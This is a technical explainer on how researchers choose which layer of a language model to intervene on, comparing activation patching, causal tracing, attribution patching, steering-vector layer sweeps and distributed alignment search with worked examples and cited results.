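# Choosing intervention layers in large language models by activation patching or by trained search

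## What does it mean to intervene at a layer, and why does the layer matter?

A large language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a few dozen processing steps called layers to produce a probability for every possible next token. Researchers often alter the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, either to learn how a model arrives at an answer or to get a different answer without retraining it. Such an alteration is called an intervention. An intervention at a poorly chosen layer can have no effect or make the model's behaviour worse.

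There are two standard ways to choose a layer. In activation patching, a researcher copies internal numbers from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes. In a trained search, the researcher fits an intervention at many layers and keeps the layer that scores best. The fitting uses gradient descent, which adjusts parameters in small steps to lower an error. Both methods have substitutes that require less computation.

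### Layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer then computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the work of layer $l$ as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps:

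$$\mathbf{x}^{\text{mid}} = \mathbf{x}^{l} + \text{attention}^{l}(\mathbf{x}^{l}), \qquad \mathbf{x}^{l+1} = \mathbf{x}^{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}^{l}(\mathbf{x}^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{l}$ stands for all the vectors, one per token position. The attention block moves information between positions, and the vector at a position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. Each layer only adds to the vectors, so they form a running total from the bottom of the model to the top, called the residual stream. The state at a layer is the value of the residual stream after that layer.

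Each token position has its own state at every layer, so a site in the model is a layer together with one or more positions. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a fairly small model with states of 3,584 numbers each, has 28 layers, so a 100-token prompt has 2,800 single-position sites.

The model produces its answer from the state at the last position after the last layer. Laubrock points out in *Represented but misread* (2026) that when a prompt contains a text followed by a question, information about the text can reach the answer only through the positions after the text. The information therefore has to move from the text's positions to later ones in one or more layers.

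### Three forms of intervention

*ReFT* (2024), which introduced a family of methods for adapting models through their states instead of their weights (the fixed parameters), contains a definition that fits almost every method in this field. An intervention is a triple $\langle \Phi, P, l \rangle$: a function $\Phi$ that takes a state and returns a state, a set of positions $P$, and a layer $l$. Right after the model has computed layer $l$, the researcher overwrites

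$$\mathbf{h}^{(l)}_p \leftarrow \Phi\big(\mathbf{h}^{(l)}_p\big) \quad \text{for every position } p \in P$$

and leaves the other positions alone. The layers above then run as usual on the altered states. The definition supposes that $\Phi$ has learned parameters, but the appendix of *ReFT* writes steering methods without any training in the same notation. Three choices of $\Phi$ cover most of the literature.

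**Copying a state.** The function ignores the state $\mathbf{b}$ that it receives from the base run, the run under intervention, and returns the state $\mathbf{s}$ from the same site in a source run on a different input:

$$\Phi(\mathbf{b}) = \mathbf{s}$$

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Louvre is in" as the source prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the base prompt. The researcher runs the source prompt and saves its activations, then runs the base prompt with a chosen activation replaced by the saved one. If the score of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Rome", the copied activation carried information about the landmark. What the experiment can find depends on the prompts. If the source were an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, the same procedure would locate activations that carry information about the prompt's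 language. Whole-state patching copies the entire state and involves no learning.

**Adding a steering vector.** The function shifts the state by a fixed vector $\mathbf{a}$ with strength $c$:

$$\Phi(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{h} + c\,\mathbf{a}$$

To compute the vector, researchers usually collect pairs of inputs, one showing a behaviour and one showing its opposite, and average the difference between the model's states on the two inputs at layer $l$. Each layer therefore has its own vector, so changing the layer also changes the vector being added.

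**Replacing a learned subspace.** A state holds many things at once, and copying all of it moves all of them. To move only one, the researcher copies only certain directions of the state:

$$\Phi(\mathbf{b}) = \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{R}^{\top}(\mathbf{R}\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{R}\mathbf{b})$$

The rows of the matrix $\mathbf{R}$ are perpendicular directions of length one. Suppose states had two numbers, with $\mathbf{b} = (2, 5)$, $\mathbf{s} = (7, 1)$ and $\mathbf{R} = (1\;\;0)$. The result is $(7, 5)$, with the first number taken from the source run and the second unchanged. In a real model the relevant directions do not correspond to single numbers, and distributed alignment search (DAS) learns them by gradient descent. When $\mathbf{R}$ has as many rows as the state has numbers, the formula returns $\mathbf{s}$. This limiting case is whole-state patching, which requires no learning.

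### Too early and too late

Consider a model that has to name the weekday a given number of days after another. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026)

 traces this computation in a Llama model. The number of days reaches the last token at layer 15, the starting day follows, and the result appears there at around layer 18. Copying in a different starting day at that day's own token stops working after about layer 17. The token still holds the day, but the model has apparently already moved a copy to the last position, and the answer now depends on the copy.

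An intervention can also have little effect because it is made at too early a layer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions that forbid a word. Replacing the model's state at a single position with the state from a run without the instruction changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01 at every layer from 0 to 17. At layer 27, in cases where the model had obeyed, the same replacement raised the probability by 0.38. In the early layers, the state at that position did not yet reflect the instruction, and later layers could still get the instruction from other positions.

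*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) shows both limits in an experiment where swapping names in the prompt disrupts a model's choice of the correct description. The marker tokens receive the information about the names, but restoring their original states before layer 13 repairs less than 5 percent of the damage, because they receive information about the wrong names again in layers 13 to 16. Restoring the name tokens works only up to about the same depth. The best layer for an intervention therefore depends on the token position.

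Not every model moves information between tokens in this way. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had models complete rhyming couplets and replaced some of their internal states with states from a prompt with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the last word of the first line controlled the rhyme until about layer 30. After that, the line break controlled it, and patching the line break at layer 33 redirected 63 percent of completions. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the last word controlled the rhyme at every layer, and patching the line break had almost no effect.

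Steering at a layer can fail even when that layer holds the relevant information. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) found that a simple classifier recognised emotions best from the last layer of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Adding a "joy" vector there raised the measured joy of the output by only 0.02, the same as a random vector. At layer 18 the gain was 0.15, although with 30 prompts its confidence interval just included zero. They attribute the difference to the output word already being settled by the last layer. Steering can also fail at very early layers. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the two classes used to build a refusal vector could be separated with 65 to 88 percent accuracy from the states at layers 0 to 2, yet steering there had no effect or a slightly negative one. Later layers may also cancel the effect of steering at an earlier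 one. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering at one layer faded within a few layers.

### A steering curve for Llama-8B

In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) tried to make the 32-layer model Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer yes-or-no questions more conscientiously. They computed a steering vector for each layer by averaging the differences between about 700 pairs of answers, then measured the probability of the conscientious answer on 100 other questions.

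Without steering, that probability was 82.06 percent. Adding the vector at an early layer barely changed it, adding it at layer 15 raised it, and adding it at other layers lowered it. Among the automatic rules the paper compared for choosing a layer, drawing at random from the middle third of the model gave 81.89 percent, slightly below the unsteered level. The paper's own rule, which favours layers where the individual differences are widely spread, gave 87.09 percent.

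The choice of layer can even reverse the effect of steering. On the same trait, Qwen2.5-3B started at 69.41 percent, fell to about 61 percent with steering at layer 21, and rose to 77.87 percent with steering at layer 35. Layer 35 is the last layer of that model, and Wang and colleagues found steering useless at the last layer of theirs, so avoiding the last layer is not a safe rule. The common advice to steer in the middle is not safe either. On two models in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, steering at the middle layer produced exactly the same text as no steering.

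### Best for what?

Researchers intervene for at least three purposes, and these need not favour the same layer.

To explain a computation, a researcher looks for the place where the model holds or uses a piece of information. At a good site, changing that information changes the output as the explanation predicts. Failed patches also help, because the layer at which a patch stops working shows when in the forward pass the information moved.

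Steering has a more practical goal, to change the behaviour across many prompts while keeping the text fluent, even if the chosen layer is not where the model normally determines that behaviour. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses one measure to choose the layer for detecting a behaviour and another to choose the layers for steering it. The steering measure selects five neighbouring layers because, according to the paper, the causal effect is spread across several.

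Editing a stored fact permanently changes the model's weights, so it falls outside the definition in *ReFT*, which covers only changes during a run. The aim is to make the edit last without damaging the model's other knowledge. *Behemoth* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic facts, compares patching with two editing methods. At the token naming the subject of a fact, patching singled out the first feed-forward block. That block was also the best place to edit with ROME, which rewrites the weights of a single block. With ordinary fine-tuning, however, editing the last blocks preserved accuracy best, so the best layer depended on the editing method even though the aim was the same.

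Zhang and colleagues treat locating and steering as separate stages and criticize earlier surveys for often failing to distinguish them. The two are easy to confuse because patching and steering experiments both produce a curve over layers with a peak.

### Four ways of choosing

Activation patching picks the layer where copying a state from one run into another changes the output most. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) runs a prompt with cues about the user's identity and again without them, then repeats the run without cues, replacing one layer's last-token state with the one from the run with cues. The paper uses the layers identified this way in its later analyses and interventions.

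A trained search fits the intervention before evaluating the layer. It may train a separate intervention at each candidate site or learn weights over the sites. *ReFT* tunes the set of layers on development data, along with the number of positions to intervene on at the start and end of the prompt.

The most direct method is the outcome sweep, which tests the finished intervention at every layer on validation data and keeps the layer that performs best. Contrastive activation addition, a widely used steering method, uses this sweep to select its layer. The sweep requires many runs of the steered model, and a full one in *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) took 110.

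An activation score avoids most or all of those runs. The researcher stores the model's states on contrasting inputs and computes a score for each layer, such as the distance between the two groups of states. *Sweep Less, Steer More* uses such a score to shortlist one or three layers, which reduces the steered runs from 110 to 5 or 15.

Papers often describe patching and activation scores as "training-free", meaning that nobody fits parameters by gradient descent to choose the layer. These methods still need data and labels. Nguyen and colleagues train nothing, but their score needs about 700 pairs in which someone has marked the answer that shows the trait. Their own term, "validation-free", is narrower and means that choosing the layer requires no steering runs on held-out examples. Patching needs matched prompts that differ in the right respect and a known difference in output to measure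 against. Attribution patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda recommend for speeding up work on large models, uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches, but it doesn't update any parameters.

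## How does activation patching pick a layer without training?

Activation patching finds the sites where a model holds information that its answer still depends on, so it picks the layer that best explains the model's computation.

### The procedure

Activation patching starts with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and have different answers. A standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". Changing only the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. As with the landmark prompts earlier, patching can then trace only what differs between the prompts, which here is the repeated name. The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that each position in one corresponds to the same position in the other.

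With the pairs ready, the researcher goes through five steps:

1. Run the source prompt and save the state at every candidate site.
2. Run the base prompt and record its output.
3. Run the base prompt again, overwrite the state at one site with the saved one, and let the layers above recompute everything from there.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards that of the source run.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every site and every pair, and average over the pairs.

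The usual measure is the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts all the scores into probabilities. The logit difference, LD, is the logit of the source prompt's answer minus the logit of the base prompt's answer. Recovery at layer $l$ and position $p$ is then

$$\text{recovery}(l, p) = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}}(l, p) - \text{LD}_{\text{base}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{source}} - \text{LD}_{\text{base}}}$$

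Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the source run, −2 in the base run and 2.5 after the patch. The patch has closed 4.5 of the 6-point gap between the two runs, so recovery is 0.75. A recovery of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and a negative value means it moved the logit difference away from the source run.

The subtraction also removes any constant bias towards one answer. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, notes that GPT-2 Small has a fixed bias of about 1 logit towards "John" over "Mary", while the whole logit difference on the task is only about 3. This bias adds the same constant to all three terms of the formula, so it cancels.

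Recovery is a ratio, so a pair on which the two runs barely differ can distort the average. Suppose a patch produces a shift of 3 on a pair whose runs differ by 6, and a shift of 0.5 on a pair whose runs differ by 0.1. The recoveries are 0.5 and 5, and their average of 2.75 describes neither pair. Dividing the summed shifts by the summed differences gives 3.5/6.1, or 0.57. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) do the equivalent in *Whose Effect Is It?* by dividing the mean effect by the mean total effect. Another remedy is to drop pairs with very small differences.

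### Peak or edge

Nanda patched GPT-2 Small's activations on the IOI prompts above, at every layer and position. In the early layers, patching had an effect only at the second name. Between layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last token and stayed there. Patching the positions in between had no effect at any layer.

Two of the high values in such a sweep are guaranteed by the setup. The prompts differ only in the second name, so copying its state before the first layer must give a recovery of 1. The model computes its answer from the last position, so copying that position's state after the final layer must also give 1. The highest point of the curve at either position therefore can't identify the useful layer, which is at the edge of the plateau, where recovery falls at the name and rises at the last token.

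A peak in recovery is informative at token positions that neither contain the whole change to the prompt nor produce the output. For example, at the last token of a long name, recovery rises as the model combines the parts of the name and falls once later tokens have received the result.

Neither an edge nor a peak in the curve shows how the model uses the information. Nanda knew from other work that attention heads (separate units within an attention block) in layers 7 and 8 pass on a signal that the second name is a repeat. If those heads had copied the name itself, the curve could have looked the same.

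Comparing layer numbers across papers requires checking whether the state was copied before or after the layer. Nanda copies the state at the start of a layer, while Tanyel and Ayvaz copy it after a layer, so Nanda's layer 8 is their layer 7.

### Why copying a whole layer cannot rank layers

Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that copying the activations at every position in a layer always reproduces the source run's output, whichever layer the researcher picks. This is simpler than patching selected positions, but it can't show which layer to choose.

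Let $\mathbf{H}^{l}$ be the states at all positions after layer $l$. The layers above compute the output from these states alone, so the output is $f_l(\mathbf{H}^{l})$ for some function $f_l$. If the two prompts have the same length and padding, $f_l$ is the same in both runs. Copying the whole layer from the source run into the base run then makes the base run output $f_l(\mathbf{H}^{l}_{\text{source}})$, which is also the source run's output, so recovery is exactly 1 at every layer.

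Patching can only choose a layer together with a position. Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this in Qwen2.5-0.5B with a movie review whose positive and negative versions differ in two words, an adjective and a verb. At layer 2, copying the state of either word alone moves the answer about half as far as copying the whole layer, because the model still uses the other word's state from the base run.

Recovery can exceed 100 percent at a site that covers only some positions, because the patched run mixes states from two inputs and the mixture can favour an answer more strongly than either input does. In Pythia-410M, copying the states of both words restored 120 percent of the difference at layer 14 and 122 percent at layer 15. Of the seven models that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested on the task, only Pythia-410M exceeded 100 percent.

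### Causal tracing

The best-known layer sweep, causal tracing, differs slightly in that it needs no second prompt. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, recalls facts such as the city of the Space Needle. The source run uses the ordinary prompt, and the base run uses the same prompt with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens, at three times the standard deviation of such vectors.

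Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to about 8.5 percent. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token helped most at layer 15, where it recovered 8.7 percentage points, a little under half of the loss.

That layer is the best on average, but the most effective layer varies from fact to fact. When Meng and colleagues used the most effective layer for each fact, the average probability rose to 19.5 percent, 11 points above the noised level. For some facts, the effect peaked at a token other than the last one in the subject. In "Windows Media Player", for example, the token that mattered for recalling the manufacturer was "Windows".

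They then tested whether the feed-forward or the attention blocks were responsible. Restoring the output of one block had almost no effect, so they restored a window of ten neighbouring blocks at once and plotted the result at a layer near the middle. For feed-forward blocks at the last subject token, the effect peaked at layer 17, which corresponds to restoring layers 13 to 22 together. Window sizes vary between papers, and the default in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) is five.

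Whole-state patching has less need for windows than block patching, because the state is a running total and a single block's output is only a small part of it. A state curve shows where the information is present in the model, while a block curve shows which layers add it.

### Choices that move the peak

Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied the settings of such sweeps one at a time in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Their models are now old and small, with at most 6 billion parameters, and they patched the outputs of blocks and attention heads rather than whole states. But most of their reasons for preferring one setting over another do not depend on model size.

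Researchers repeated the factual-recall experiment with 145 pairs of real prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, to compare adding noise with swapping in a matched prompt. The effect of patching the feed-forward blocks peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but that peak almost disappeared with matched prompts. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with matched prompts. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, matched prompts gave the more concentrated result.

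Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disturbs more than the information it is meant to remove. Their evidence comes from the indirect object identification (IOI) task, where certain heads find the right name by attending to it. On normal prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Swapping a name in the prompt redirected them to the other name, while under noise they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring a group of earlier heads that guide them repaired the output fully after a name swap but only about halfway after noise. They call this evidence tentative, and they recommend using matched prompts instead of noise wherever suitable ones exist.

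The noise must also be strong enough to change the model's answers. When Meng and colleagues used noise of one standard deviation instead of three, the answers hardly changed, so patching had almost nothing to restore.

**Probability or logit difference.** If the model in the invented example gives all its probability to the two answers, logit differences of −2, 2.5 and 4 correspond to probabilities of 0.12, 0.92 and 0.98 for the source answer. Recovery is then 0.93 in probability but 0.75 in logit difference, because probability flattens out near 1. A probability curve can therefore plateau where the logit curve is still climbing.

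The choice of metric also changes how patching effects are distributed across token positions. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers on factual recall with matched prompts. The total at the last subject token was 4.33 times the total at the middle subject tokens when measured in probability, but only 1.22 times when measured in logit difference. The claim that recall happens at the last subject token therefore looks much stronger with probability.

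Probability also makes it hard to detect parts of a model that work against the right answer. If the base run gives that answer a probability of 0.03, no patch can lower it by more than 0.03, which is too small to distinguish from noise. With matched prompts on IOI, logit difference detected both of the GPT-2 Small heads known to lower the right answer, but probability detected only one. Logit difference is also unaffected by parts that raise the logits of all names equally. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference for these reasons.

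The heads that patching finds depend on which token differs between the prompts. In one study of indirect object identification (IOI), patching found at most one of the three main heads that write the answer when the researchers changed the second mention of the subject. When they changed the first two names, nearly every variant of the method found all three. They advise trying several tokens where the task allows it.

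One prompt in a pair is often "clean", meaning the model shows the behaviour of interest on it, and the other is "corrupted". A researcher can copy clean states into the corrupted run and look for sites that restore the behaviour, or copy corrupted states into the clean run and look for sites that break it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching in the two directions can give different results.

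Suppose the model stores a name at two positions and needs only one of them to answer. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run at either position restores the answer, so this method finds both positions. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run at either position changes nothing, because the model can still use the other, so this method finds neither. If the model needs both positions, only patching into the clean run finds them.

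Copying clean states into a corrupted run can also hide an early step. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer detects the combination. Restoring only the neuron repairs the answer, because the clean run computed its value from clean inputs. Restoring only the head has no effect while "Peace" is still corrupted. A researcher who patched only in this direction would conclude that only the second layer matters.

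Including every matched pair of prompts in both orders covers both directions. Averaging the two curves would hide cases like the ones above, so they are worth looking at separately first.

Zhang and Nanda compared patching a window of feed-forward blocks together with patching each block alone and adding up the effects. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 blocks, joint patching gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum. Patching single blocks produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

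They offer two explanations for why restoring several blocks together can have a larger effect than restoring them one at a time. Restoring them together may keep corrupted information from entering between them, which would be an effect of the method. Or the blocks may carry out one computation that none of them can manage alone, which would be a real property of the model. Since the curve is consistent with both, they advise patching single layers first and using windows of several layers only if the single-layer effects are small.

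### Attribution patching

Each patch requires a separate run of the model. Attribution patching estimates all of them together from a gradient. With $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ for the base and source states at a site and $m$ for the output measure,

$$\text{estimated effect} = (\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{b})^{\top} \, \frac{\partial m}{\partial \mathbf{h}} \bigg|_{\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{b}}$$

The gradient measures how fast the output changes as the state begins to move away from $\mathbf{b}$. Multiplying it by the full difference assumes the output keeps changing at that rate all the way to $\mathbf{s}$. One backward pass through the model computes the gradients for every site.

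The assumption is reasonable for small changes. Nanda, who introduced the method, reports that it works decently for the outputs of single heads but badly for the residual stream, which researchers usually patch to choose a layer. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) tested the approximation only on neurons and parts of attention heads. They write that for larger components and short prompts, exact patching takes so little compute that their work offers no benefit. Attribution patching is more useful for searching inside a layer that has already been chosen, or for prompts with thousands of positions to try.

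Kramár and colleagues rank all components by the estimate and then patch the top ones exactly, which exposes any that the estimate overrates. Components that the estimate wrongly puts near zero rank too low to be patched, so this check misses them. Their improved method, AtP\*, targets these false negatives, for which they found two common causes.

The first is saturated attention. Attention heads turn scores into weights between 0 and 1 along a curve that is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and their score difference is 8 in the base run and −2 in the source run. Its weight on the first token falls from 0.9997 to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. The slope at the base score is only 0.0003, so over a change of 10 the gradient estimate of the drop is 0.003. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network.

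The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of +1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a tenth, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, ten times too small. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In the pass that blocks the layer carrying the −9, the estimate is +10.

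On a factual prompt in Pythia-12B, the attention correction removed most of the false negatives among attention components. Blocking layers, the second correction, recovered several important neurons. It matters less when the researcher averages over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt usually do not cancel on others. Neither correction is guaranteed to catch every important component, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of the low-ranked components and calculate from the results how large an effect they could still have missed.

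More recent work places most of the error elsewhere. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, expand the true effect one order further. With $\boldsymbol{\delta} = \mathbf{s} - \mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{G}$ for the gradient's own rate of change, the largest part of the error is usually

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top} \mathbf{G}\, \boldsymbol{\delta}$$

They computed this curvature both through the whole network and for the patched component alone. The whole-network curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were practically uncorrelated. They conclude that corrections that deal only with the nearest nonlinear step, like the one for attention weights, leave most of the error in place.

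Dividing the size of the error term by the size of the original estimate gives a warning score. A score near 0 means the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Adding the error term corrects the estimate. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that applies the correction in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82 percent. Exact patching is still the better choice for a short list of layers, because it takes a single forward pass per site, while the correction takes an extra backward pass.

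### Signs that a sweep has failed

A sweep can also go wrong even when it uses no approximation. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) appended a correct or an incorrect answer to each of 300 questions on finance, medicine and transport. At each layer, Marín copied the state from the run with the correct answer into the run with the incorrect one and measured how much of the correct token's logit this restored.

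In LLaMA-2 13B, recovery was close to zero throughout, averaging −0.01 in the middle layers and −0.05 in the late ones. In StableLM-2 1.6B, it was about 1 at every depth, including the first layer, and 1.38 on one group of questions. Marín traced the StableLM result to a software fault that misaligned the saved states with the layers, so every patch inserted a state from near the end of the model. Marín discarded that model but accepted the LLaMA-2 result as real and interpreted it as a sign that no single layer controls the answer.

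The proof about whole layers also casts doubt on the LLaMA-2 result. According to the method description, the two runs differ only in the last token. Earlier positions cannot attend to later ones, so their states are identical in both runs. Copying the last state is then the same as copying the whole layer, and recovery should be exactly 1 at every layer. A flat line at zero would mean that the patch did not work. The only reason the result might still stand is that some example answers in the paper's appendix are whole sentences, and the argument does not hold for those.

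The same proof weakens Marín's reasons for rejecting StableLM-2, which are that patching the first layer cannot restore an answer and that recovery cannot exceed 1. When prompts differ only in the last token, patching the first layer must restore the answer, and the Pythia result shows that recovery can exceed 1 at other kinds of site. The recovery value of 1.38 still indicates a fault, because the correct value here is exactly 1.

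If recovery is near zero at every layer, the code may not have applied the patch, or may have applied it at the wrong position. The model may also hold the information at several positions, so that patching one is not enough. Or the source and base outputs may be so close that the ratio is mostly noise. In Marín's LLaMA-2 results, the standard deviation across questions was almost 1. High recovery at every layer suggests that the patch inserts states from the wrong layer, or that the site includes everything that differs between the runs.

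Two quick controls catch most programming errors. Copying a state from the base run onto itself must change nothing. Copying all positions of a layer from the source run must give a recovery of 1.

### Choosing the layer on separate questions

Even in a sound sweep, the layer with the highest score owes some of that score to luck, because the sweep compares many noisy measurements. Testing that layer on the same prompts would overstate its effect. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by fixing its choice of layers before the test.

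In one study, researchers gave models multiple-choice questions and let them consult an expert for a fee. The models often asked even when asking was certain to lose points. To find which internal states carried the fee's effect on this decision, the researchers used 128 calibration questions and patched eight layers at three positions: the number stating the fee, the end of the scoring rules, and the last token of the prompt. They patched in both directions and subtracted the effect of random changes of the same size. For each of three models, they then settled on one layer at the fee number and one at the last token.

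The search had two restrictions. At the last token, You and colleagues excluded layers beyond 90 percent of the model's depth. This is sensible because copying the last state near the output amounts to copying the answer, and an unrestricted sweep would tend to pick the final layers. The second restriction concerns Gemma-4-E4B-it, whose last 18 layers reuse attention information from earlier layers. From layer 23 onward, patching the states at earlier positions has no effect because nothing reads them. Copying a whole layer there also may not reproduce the source output, because the proof assumes that each layer reads only from the one below.

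The test used 512 questions from a different dataset, with both the original and reworded prompts. Three models, two sites, three changes to the prompt and two wordings gave 36 comparisons. To pass, a patch had to shift the decision significantly in both directions, with the same signs as on the calibration questions. Eighteen comparisons passed. The effect of introducing a cost passed at both sites in Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. The effect of describing the cost as a waiting time passed at the last token in all three models, but not at the cost number.

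## How does a trained search pick a layer?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) tests for one piece of information at a time, whereas whole-state patching copies everything in a state. The researcher hypothesizes what the model computes on the way to its answer, then uses gradient descent to search for the part of a state that carries that information. The best layer is the one where changing that part changes the answer as predicted. Like patching, DAS is therefore a search for the layer that best explains the computation.

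### Two variables in one question

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses multiple-choice questions. In one, the model is told that coconuts are brown and must choose their colour from A. red, B. orange, C. brown and D. purple. Mueller and colleagues hypothesise that a model first finds the position of the right option, here 3, and then looks up the letter at that position, here C. Position and letter are causal variables, meaning quantities that the model computes and uses if the hypothesis is right.

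To tell the variables apart, the researcher needs pairs of prompts on which copying one or the other leads to different answers. Ordinary lettering never provides such a pair, because the first option is always A. Some of the benchmark's prompts therefore label the options with random letters. Suppose the source prompt asks about a brown box and offers Q. brown, M. black, T. white and K. grey. Its right answer has position 1 and letter Q. An intervention on the coconut question can now have three outcomes:

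| Copied from the box question | Expected answer to the coconut question |
|---|---|
| Neither variable | C |
| Position | A, the letter of the first option in the coconut question |
| Letter | Q, which is not among the coconut question's options |

A researcher looking for the position variable labels this pair with A, and one looking for the letter variable labels it with Q. The prompts and the rest of the procedure are the same.

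### Learning the directions

For a given layer and token position, DAS starts with $k$ random directions of length one, all perpendicular to each other. These are the rows of $\mathbf{R}$ in the earlier formula for replacing a subspace. DAS applies that formula to each pair of prompts, and the patched model gives a probability to every possible answer. If $y^{*}$ is the answer that the hypothesis predicts for a pair, the loss is

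$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{R}) = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log p_{\mathbf{R}}(y^{*})$$

where $p_{\mathbf{R}}$ is the probability after the replacement. Gradient descent lowers the loss by turning the directions in $\mathbf{R}$, while the model's weights stay fixed. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the patched model's answer is $y^{*}$.

The researcher should measure IIA on pairs held out from training, because DAS fits many parameters. *MIB* uses 16 directions for the position variable, which means fitting about 65,000 parameters in Llama-3.1-8B, whose states have 4,096 dimensions. For the letter variable it uses 2,048 directions, half the state's dimensions, which means fitting over 8 million parameters, and the training set contains only 110 colour questions.

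*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DAS, uses a tiny network to show why a researcher would learn directions instead of copying some of the state's own numbers. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and decides whether both are 1. It has two hidden numbers and outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) give the hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28).

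With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying only the first input should change the answer to "true". Copying the first hidden number gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". The first input affects both hidden numbers because the network rotates its inputs by 20 degrees. Copying along the direction (0.94, 0.34) instead gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, so the output changes to "true". A researcher who tried only the individual hidden numbers would wrongly conclude that the network does not represent its first input separately.

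### A separate training for each layer

Gradient descent can adjust a direction in small steps, but it cannot adjust the layer this way because layers are discrete. In standard DAS, the researcher fixes the layer, the token position and the number of directions before training. To find the best layer, the researcher trains a new $\mathbf{R}$ at every candidate layer and compares the IIAs.

Geiger and colleagues did this at three of the twelve layers of BERT, an older language model. They had trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They hypothesized that the model determines whether the first word implies the second and whether the sentences contain a negation, then combines the two results. With the largest of three subspace sizes, IIA was 0.67 at layer 7, 1.00 at layer 9 and 0.86 at layer 11. Layer 9 also scored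 highest with the two smaller sizes. These figures are the best of three training runs and were measured on the training pairs, so they are probably somewhat too high for every layer.

An IIA of 1.00 at layer 9 did not establish what that layer contains. In the subspace for the relation between the words, Geiger and colleagues found directions that carried only the identity of one word, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that the subspace recorded the two words, although it had appeared to store a judgement that a taxi is a car. Copying both words changes the answer in the same way as copying the relation between them would. The layer with the highest IIA can therefore come before the layer at which the model computes the variable.

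Researchers now repeat the training more thoroughly. *MIB* trains at every layer and, for the multiple-choice questions, at two token positions per layer (the letter of the right option and the end of the prompt). Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so each variable requires 64 trainings. The benchmark keeps the better position at each layer.

In Gemma-2-2B, Mueller and colleagues found the position variable first at the token of the right letter and then, from the middle layers, at the last token. The letter appeared at the last token only in later layers. This order matches their hypothesis, and it makes "the layer that holds the answer" ambiguous. In the coconut example, intervening on the last token should produce A if done in the middle layers and Q if done nearer the output.

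### Learning the size and the token position

Later versions of DAS learn some of the settings that researchers must choose in the original. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns how many directions a variable needs. To determine this for a state of 1,024 numbers, standard DAS would in principle need up to 1,024 training runs at each layer.

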